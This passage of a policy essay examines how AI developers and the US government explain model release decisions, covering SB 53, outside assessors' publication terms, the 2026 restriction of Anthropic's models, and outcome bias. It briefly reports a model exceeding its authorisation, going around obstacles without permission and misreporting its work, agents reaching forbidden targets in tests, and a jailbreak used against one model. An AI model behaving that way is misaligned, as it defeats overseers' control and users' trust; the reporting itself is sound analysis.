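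SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include embarrassment or the fear of being sued. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. These are good rules, but they apply only to what the developer puts in the document. A developer does not have to justify leaving out a reason that the law never required, so leaving reasons out is easier than redacting them.

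The reporting duty also depends on deployment. A company does not have to publish a transparency report if it decides not to release a model, or if it gives the model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. Large developers must separately send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state exempts those summaries from its public records law.

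SB 53 forbids a developer from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that gives its honest reason for a decision can rely on that exception, especially if it has a dated record of what its reviewers knew.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. They also note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

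New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators first passed in June 2025 let the state's attorney general ask to read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of California's SB 53. The agreed version gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, it centres on published frameworks and test summaries and doesn't make a company explain each release decision.

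The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires developers to give the AI Office a Model Report that includes their "Reasons for proceeding". The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but developers can remove anything that would undermine the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code does not require the summary to include the reasons for proceeding, so a developer can comply by explaining its decision to the regulator and publishing only a description of the results and safeguards.

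### What readers could check about GPT-6.1 Astra

None of these laws required OpenAI to explain why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it gave a short explanation. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

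This is informative because OpenAI named two specific faults, so readers will know which two behaviours to ask about when it releases a successor. OpenAI's remark about laziness suggests how a newer model could be worse in one respect. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also be more willing to go around it without permission. Refusing to release a model is also easier to explain than releasing it, because one failed condition is enough to justify refusing, whereas to justify a release, a company has to show that it met every condition.

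Readers still can't check the explanation. Jain called the bar "extremely high" but did not say what it was, which tests the model failed or by how much. The statement also did not say who made the decision. OpenAI had already reported that the previous model never tried to reach forbidden targets in the traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The same figure for GPT-6.1 Astra would have shown readers how much worse it did. Publishing it would not help attackers and would reveal almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

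Without a number, outsiders can't rule out other explanations. A company may delay a product because it costs too much to run or a competitor has just launched something better, but cite safety because that is more flattering. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so it is unclear how much OpenAI would have said without the press coverage.

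### What drug companies left out

The evidence is better on how companies explain unwelcome decisions about their own products. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems and usually explains how to fix them. For years the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public had to rely on the company's account. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

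Peter Lurie and his colleagues worked at the FDA and could read both the letters and the press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), they examined 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013, split them into 687 separate statements about problems, and checked which of these the companies had mentioned.

The press releases covered 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. They covered similarly small shares of the statements about safety (22 of 150) and about whether the drug worked (30 of 191), according to figures that RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quoted from the study. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters. In another 21% of cases, the release matched nothing in the letter. So in about two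 cases out of five, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company.

The press releases gave less detail than the letters partly because they were much shorter and nobody required companies to match the letters' level of detail, as the trade journal Pink Sheet (2015) pointed out. But companies also left out facts that would have fitted in one sentence. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and only 59% of those companies disclosed the request, according to PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (2015). Although their sample was small, the researchers found few features of companies or applications that clearly predicted more disclosure, so investors and patients would have had trouble guessing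 which companies to believe.

The FDA changed its practice ten years later. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters about drugs that it later approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. The agency had long treated the letters as confidential, but removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information was enough to make them publishable.

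The comparison with AI is imperfect because the drug companies were explaining a regulator's refusal, while an AI company mostly explains its own approvals. An AI company is therefore more likely to leave out evidence against release than the reasons for it. Drug companies had an additional reason to be frank, since investors can sue over misleading statements about a product, yet they still omitted most of the bad news. An AI company's press office is unlikely to report a committee's doubts more fully.

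The committee should therefore write the public statement itself, or at least approve it. An outside assessor could also use Lurie's method, dividing the decision record into separate points and counting how many appear in the public statement. The assessor could publish the percentage without revealing anything confidential. The short version of the Model M decision would score 100% for the members' grounds and 0% for the test results.

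### What outside assessors may publish

An assessor can do this only if the company lets it publish what it finds. METR (2025) reviewed the tests OpenAI had run on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. METR made 17 recommendations, which also went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

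METR has since won better terms for some of its work. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about what they could do instead. Each company could redact non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project silently before approving the use of its information, so the public might never have found out if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left.

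METR also writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its judgment. An assessor that depends on a company's cooperation for its next project has a reason to be gentle even when its contract gives it complete freedom.

Describing redactions takes little effort. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, one of its staff, Lucas Sato, listed the redacted material in an online comment: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He added that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report on the Hugging Face incident, opens with a similar statement. Readers have to trust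 the assessor's judgment, but they know that someone independent saw the missing text.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring that same summer had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times reported that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, that OpenAI could redact it, and that the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions on their own. So the rules for publication have not steadily improved, and they can differ between two projects at one company in the same month.

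| Arrangement | The company's control over publication | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR disclosed that it needed approval |
| METR on four companies, early 2026 | No approval of the report, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | METR noted those it thought highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, summer 2026 | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | The evaluators could not disclose them on their own |
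| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic redacts its own report, and the reviewers publish their own comments | The reviewers give their view on whether they were reasonable |

Apollo's terms for its work at OpenAI are among the better ones, but they govern only information that Apollo receives. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't describe the significance of documents it doesn't know about. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

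The other assessors that started work under OpenAI's November agreements also have limits on what they publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, ITPro reports.

Critics focus on how much access the assessors have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*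 (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the access limits it describes also appear in the assessors' announcements.

For someone who wants to know why OpenAI released a model, what the assessments cover matters as much as the access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, during which OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions. Transluce could then compare the company's reasons with its evidence and, if the terms allow, publish the comparison.

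The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have a stronger position on paper, and an early trial went well. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report and agreed with the company that its Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations.

That case was easy because the reviewer and the company agreed that the risk was low. The arrangement will face a harder test when a reviewer concludes that a profitable model is dangerous. Anthropic's policy rarely requires a review, and a company that chooses its own reviewer could pick a sympathetic one.

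### Reasons for a small audience

These outside reviewers read reasons that the public never sees. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the American law professor Ashley Deeks makes the best-known case that such reasons are still worth writing. The paper looks at US national security decisions that the government can't explain in public. When judges and agencies give public reasons, they tend to decide better, abuse their power less and follow the law more closely. Deeks argues that officials get some of these benefits even when they give their reasons in secret.

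Deeks's examples of audiences for secret reasons include courts, congressional committees, other officials and foreign allies. She also discusses a "notional public", the readers an official may imagine even though the document is classified. An official who has to persuade any of these audiences must put an argument into words, and a weak argument is easier to notice in writing. Deeks claims only that secret reasons are "a modest yet achievable way" to check and improve decisions.

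The argument applies well to a release committee. Before the vote on Model M, an outside reader with the full record could ask Ada why she ignored the longer test and ask Cleo why nobody had checked the rivals' figures. The general public, seeing only a redacted statement, couldn't ask such precise questions. An expert reader who wants accuracy and hasn't taken a side also resembles the audience that Lerner and Tetlock found most likely to make people think self-critically.

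Deeks relies on legal analysis and examples from government, so she doesn't estimate how much giving reasons improves decisions. The benefit also depends on the reader. Officials in the same administration may share assumptions, and an assessor may hesitate to upset a company it hopes to work with again. An author has little reason to worry about a bad argument if the reader can't ask questions or report a problem to anyone with power.

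The people who owe the explanation can also stop giving it. Deeks later criticised an administration for cutting back in-person classified briefings to congressional committees, and urged Congress to resist. A company could similarly end an assessor's access by letting their contract expire. A sealed arrangement is more secure if a law or a long contract guarantees the reader's access.

The public has to trust the reader, which is harder when even the standard is secret, as it is in the US government's 2026 framework for reviewing models. A sealed reader can earn some trust by publishing a short certificate after each decision. For Model M, the reader could certify that the members wrote down their reasons before they voted, that the record includes evidence against release, that the public statement matches the record, and that the redactions are reasonable. It would name any point it could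 not confirm.

The reader also needs to receive the record early enough to influence the release. A reader who receives it on March 3 can ask Ada about the longer test before she votes on March 4. If the reader asks in April, customers will have had the model for weeks, and the committee will be defending a decision it has already made.

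## Blocking and approving models without stated reasons: the US government in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models without telling the public why. That summer it also began approving which customers could use other new models first, under rules it has not published. The government can restrict any company's products and punish companies that disobey, while a company's release committee can stop only that company's products. The people affected by the government's decisions therefore had even more reason to want an explanation.

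### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. It had built the model on Mythos 5, a more capable system with strong hacking abilities. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model.

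The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Five U.S. senators (2026) wrote in a letter that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

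Lutnick told Anthropic which legal powers he was using but very little about why. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and that the government saw a risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were needed.

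Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), posted the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order. It concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing.

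The public heard about the restriction from Anthropic. The government had not announced it, so it disclosed less than a reviewer that publishes only outcomes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis, so outside lawyers had to guess which statute Lutnick had used. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he gave a reason in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that the risks had fallen, but readers couldn't make the comparison because he had never publicly described the earlier risks.

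Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the government acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. Dawn reports that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch. If that is right, the government reversed its decision within three days, and a proper explanation would have included what it had learned in between.

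The press also obtained the letters that ended the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for the organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the June 30 letter, which Reuters saw and DW describes, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

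### Two explanations that don't quite fit

The jailbreak and the fear of foreign military intelligence point to different problems. Restricting foreigners made sense if officials mainly feared foreign spies. But an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner could, and Lutnick's order left Americans free to use both models. The two explanations may still be compatible, because a jailbreak could give a foreign intelligence service abilities that the safeguards would otherwise have withheld. Anthropic replied that the same abilities were already widely available. Outsiders can't tell whether the government disagreed or had another, unstated worry.

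Anthropic also objected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the government would have to stop nearly every new release. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, and the government has not published its own account of the evidence. But Commerce would have had to address the argument if it had given a written reason, because the same reason would have applied to the next company whose model had a narrow jailbreak. Commerce could have replied that this jailbreak was unusually dangerous or that Mythos 5 was unusually capable. Either reply would have helped other developers judge whether their own models might be recalled.

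The reasons for lifting the controls are almost as hard to use. Of the three commitments, only the promise to find and fix security risks could cover the jailbreak, and it is very general. Another developer in the same position would not know whether the controls were lifted because Anthropic repaired a flaw or because it agreed to cooperate with the government in future.

### Approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer

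On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had vetted. The government had requested the limit but issued no public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

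The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, holds messages to AI companies that name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release, the earliest dated June 25. The government says it derived these names from confidential customer lists submitted to the office, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). So the companies probably proposed customers and officials cleared them.

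In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) estimated in early August that about 100 organisations had access. The government had published no criteria for choosing them. A hospital left off the list would not know whether officials had rejected it, whether OpenAI had never proposed it, or how it could qualify.

The reason for approving a customer could be short, such as "This company runs part of the power grid and has staff who can repair the flaws the model finds." A hospital or another utility could then compare its own case with that. If officials give no reasons, nobody can test the suspicion that they favoured companies with political connections, and officials who chose fairly can't prove that they did.

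OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, which made it harder to challenge than the order to Anthropic. But two weeks earlier the government had shown how quickly it could shut a model down. De Mooy thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

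The first was a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners.

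The order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that read only the executive order would have misunderstood what the government could do.

Officials finished the framework on time but don't plan to publish it. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy. The next day, the White House went through the framework with selected companies.

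Some of its contents leaked. According to Protect Democracy's summary of press reports, it covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access, and restrict its own employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The administration has considered including open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

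If these reports are accurate, outside experts would have useful questions, such as whether a company's own safety staff could keep testing a model during the review. The staff might find a fault in the third week that the government had missed. The framework may address this, but only the companies that have seen it would know.

### The testing centre's missing reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, could have given the public some independent evidence. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had not published all of them. Its published work included comparisons of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

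On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the article in a June 26 letter to the White House and asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* later stated as fact that the administration had stopped the reports. It added that in May the Commerce Department had removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

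The story is plausible, but it depends on anonymous sources, and a temporary pause would be less serious than a permanent ban. CAISI's reports contained evidence about models, not the government's reasons for restricting or approving them. Still, readers could have used a CAISI report on Fable 5 to judge whether the June 12 order made sense.

### The freedom-of-information suit

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records about the framework and about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It requested the rules, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for each programme. It did not request the classified benchmarks or thresholds, but it asked for an index justifying anything the agencies withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

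The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1. By then it had received no records, and the National Cyber Director's office had replied only that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by September 30. It argued that information about how the government reviewed models would go out of date within weeks because new models kept appearing.

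The government answered on October 30 with a letter and an index covering all four agencies. The news site Bot Mutiny, which describes both documents, reports that the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) in full.

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
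| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 covers material that another law keeps confidential, and here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers several kinds of internal communication, including advice to the president, discussions before a decision, and legal advice.

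The claim for withholding the draft order looks the strongest. The draft is an early version of a document the government later published, and officials discussed it with government lawyers, so releasing it could make similar discussions less candid in future. But the government also cites the draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. If the court accepts the claim, the public may still not know which law authorises the framework.

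The exemptions claimed for the framework itself are harder to accept. Exemption 1 applies to classified information, but in August the White House official spoke of the framework as though it were unclassified. The official may have been careless, or the government may have classified the document afterwards. Exemption 5 is meant mainly for advice and discussion, but the framework was finished, and officials had already shown its contents to companies. The Daily Signal reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and argues that these agencies can't claim executive privilege.

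The government also says it can't separate out even one sentence of the framework for release. That would be surprising for a seven-page document that tells companies how to take part in a voluntary programme. When Bot Mutiny published its account on November 6, it had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority. Even if it won all of these, the public would learn the rules and the names, but not necessarily why officials approved one customer and passed over another. The index does not describe any record as explaining such a choice, but the narrowed request did not ask for reasons, so officials may still have written them down.

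### The case for secrecy

The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If it published its hacking benchmarks, foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks the NSA can recognise, and developers could train their models on the tests. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a critic of the secret framework, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

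Publishing the list of trusted partners could help attackers, who might guess that a bank missing from it lacked the newest defensive tools. It would also reveal the AI companies' customer lists, which are trade secrets.

Urgency may explain the letter of June 12. If officials believed that hostile users could exploit a jailbreak, publishing a detailed explanation would have spread the technique, and taking the time to write a careful one would have left the models exposed over a weekend. Commerce regularly sends private letters to restrict chip sales to China and often follows them with public rules, according to Just Security, although it had never issued one this broad for AI models.

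None of this justifies hiding the steps of a review or the kinds of ability that trigger one. Urgency could excuse a delay of several days in explaining the decision, but Commerce had 18 days before it lifted the controls. Secrecy about the jailbreak also achieved little, because Anthropic described it in general terms on the first evening.

According to The Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy have also pointed out that the framework is still evolving. But companies have to work from some version of it now, and the government could publish that version with a date and a list of later changes, as it does with many other rules.

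### What the critics propose

De Mooy agrees that the government may reasonably review powerful models before their release, but she objects that officials have kept their discretion without accepting any procedure. She points out that export-control rules have for decades set public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while the government kept its assessment methods secret. AI rules could work the same way, with a public description of the abilities that trigger a review and a classified test for measuring them.

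She proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes:

- proceed
- proceed with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

Officials would have to give a written rationale for each outcome, based on published standards. The government's decisions that summer fit the list of outcomes easily enough. The June 12 letter was a restriction, the partial return of Mythos 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6 were limited deployments, and the June 30 letter let Anthropic proceed with conditions. But officials did not have to choose from a known list or explain their choices.

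A written rationale can still give readers very little information, as Lutnick's statement that "appropriate safeguards are in place" did. De Mooy's proposal would partly address this by requiring officials to give the developer the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a decision, with narrow redactions for national security. The developer could then appeal to a different government authority. California already asks companies to describe and justify their redactions, so the proposal would hold the government to a similar rule.

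The proposal also lets the developer release the model if the review period runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their basis for it. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely without a decision. It could also reward a developer for answering questions slowly, so the review period should probably pause while the government waits for information it has requested.

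De Mooy wants the public to receive annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. She also wants the public to be told promptly of any restriction and the basis for it. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. The annual figures would take little work to produce and would reveal almost nothing about any one model.

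Other critics ask for less. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter urging the White House to publish the framework. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat behind the June 12 order, what would remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

### What people could not do without reasons

Anthropic knew more than anyone else outside the government, but it still had to guess at the reasons for the decision. It could comply, object in public and negotiate, and it held daily talks with officials until they lifted the controls. However, it had no written finding to rebut or published test to pass. A smaller developer might not have had daily access to the Commerce Department. Going to court would also have been difficult. American courts usually judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the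 time, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from much of that review.

Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or switch to a competitor's. To choose well, they needed to know why Fable 5 was no longer available. If the government objected to narrow jailbreaks, a competitor's model could become unavailable the following week for the same reason. If it objected to foreign users, a company with only American staff could have asked Anthropic for a separate service.

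The five senators warned that customers would respond to this uncertainty by keeping American models out of important work or choosing Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, though share prices can rise for many reasons. Protect Democracy adds that a customer's own clients cannot find out whether the customer has early access to the newest models.

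Competitors could not check their models against the standard that Fable 5 had failed. Since August, the companies at the White House meeting have known the framework. Much of the industry still doesn't know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who its trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Next Web reports that the organisations that wrote to the White House argue this secrecy favours the biggest developers. Nobody has measured the advantage, but a small company that can't predict whether it will face a 30-day review will find it harder to plan a launch or reassure investors.

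Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that the June 12 order had not gone through an interagency review. He said none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. On August 3, the five senators sent the administration nine questions, including how it tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk and how a company can contest a decision. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, a format that would also suit the framework.

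Members of Congress had to make laws without the information. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the groups behind the joint letter, argued that Congress needed the whole framework to write rules for frontier AI. Congress also faced a September 30 deadline to renew the legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, but the administration had not published the programme's terms or the names of the companies that had joined.

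## Checking a decision afterwards

Most people who read a decision record do so months or years after the release, often because something has gone wrong. Suppose in November a criminal uses Model M, which Ada, Bram and Cleo released in March, to break into a hospital's computers. Several kinds of reader may then want the committee's record, each for a different purpose.

| Reader | Main question | What the reader needs |
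|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Did the company follow its own procedure? | Dates, the version reviewed, and who had authority to approve it |
| Court | Was the decision reasonable given what the company knew, and did the company describe it honestly? | The evidence and warnings on file that day, beside the public statements |
| Regulator | Did the justification meet the legal standard, and does it still hold? | The standard, the reasons, and the findings that would undo them |
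| Incident investigator | Which belief was wrong, and could anyone have known? | Each member's ground, the contrary evidence, and what happened to the conditions |
| The committee's later members | What has the committee committed itself to, and how good were its predictions? | Past standards, dissents and predictions |

The investigator would probably start with Bram, who relied on the retrained classifier. The committee had given the head of security until April 9 to have outsiders try 400 new jailbreaks. If the outsiders tried them and none worked, the committee may have been unlucky. If nobody ran the test, the vote may have been sensible and the follow-up negligent. If the outsiders found a working jailbreak and the committee never met to discuss it, the members broke their own rule. An investigator who has only the March 9 announcement can't tell these cases apart.

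Later committee members need the record even if nothing goes wrong. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so the people who review the next model may not know why their predecessors chose a particular standard.

All these readers need to know that nobody has rewritten the file. The company can give an outside reader a copy on the day of the decision. To keep the file private, it can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits even one comma. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who receives the file later can recalculate it and compare. A match proves only that the text existed when the company published the hash, not that its authors were honest. The company should also publish just one hash per decision, so that it can't prepare several versions and later produce the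 most convenient one.

### What one accident shows

Without a record, people have to judge a review body by its results. Suppose a careful body makes 20 releases, each with a 2% risk of serious harm, and a careless body makes 20 with a 10% risk each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, for the careful body and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for the careless one. At least one harm is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely with the careless body, so an observer who began with even odds and learned that a body's releases had caused some harm would end up about 73% sure that the body was careless.

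An observer who can count the harms learns something different.

| Harms in 20 releases | Chance for the careful body | Chance for the careless body | What the count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 12% | Careful, by 5.5 to 1 |
| Exactly one | 27% | 27% | Neither |
| Exactly two | 5% | 29% | Careless, by 5.4 to 1 |
| Three or more | 0.7% | 32% | Careless, by about 46 to 1 |

Exactly one harmful release out of 20 is almost no evidence either way. The harmful release favours "careless" by 5 to 1, since 10% is five times 2%, but the 19 harmless releases favour "careful" by almost as much. Yet after a single accident, the press and the public are likely to conclude the committee was careless.

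A longer history would help, but a company that releases four major models a year takes five years to reach 20, and the committee's members may have changed by then.

A decision record gives a reader evidence after every release, even if the release harms nobody. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful bodies leave the strongest objection unanswered in 10% of their records and careless bodies do so in 50%. An unanswered objection is then five times as likely in a careless body's record as in a careful one's, so finding one is evidence of carelessness. A careless body could learn to write tidy records, but a reader who suspects this can check the evidence they cite. A reader who sees only a run of good outcomes has no similar way to check whether it was luck.

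### Judging the surgeon by the patient's survival

People tend to let results influence their judgment of a decision even when the results add no new information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

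The students knew the odds, so they learned nothing from the death about whether the physician had chosen well. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference between the two ratings.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count in such a judgment still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. The study used only one medical story, so the size of the effect could be quite different for an AI release, but I expect that outcomes would influence most readers of accident reports.

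Baron and Hershey think a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. The students were wrong to judge the physician's decision by its result because they already had all the physician's information. Outsiders who read an announcement without reasons have almost none of the committee's information, so a company that publishes only outcomes can't reasonably complain when people judge it by them.

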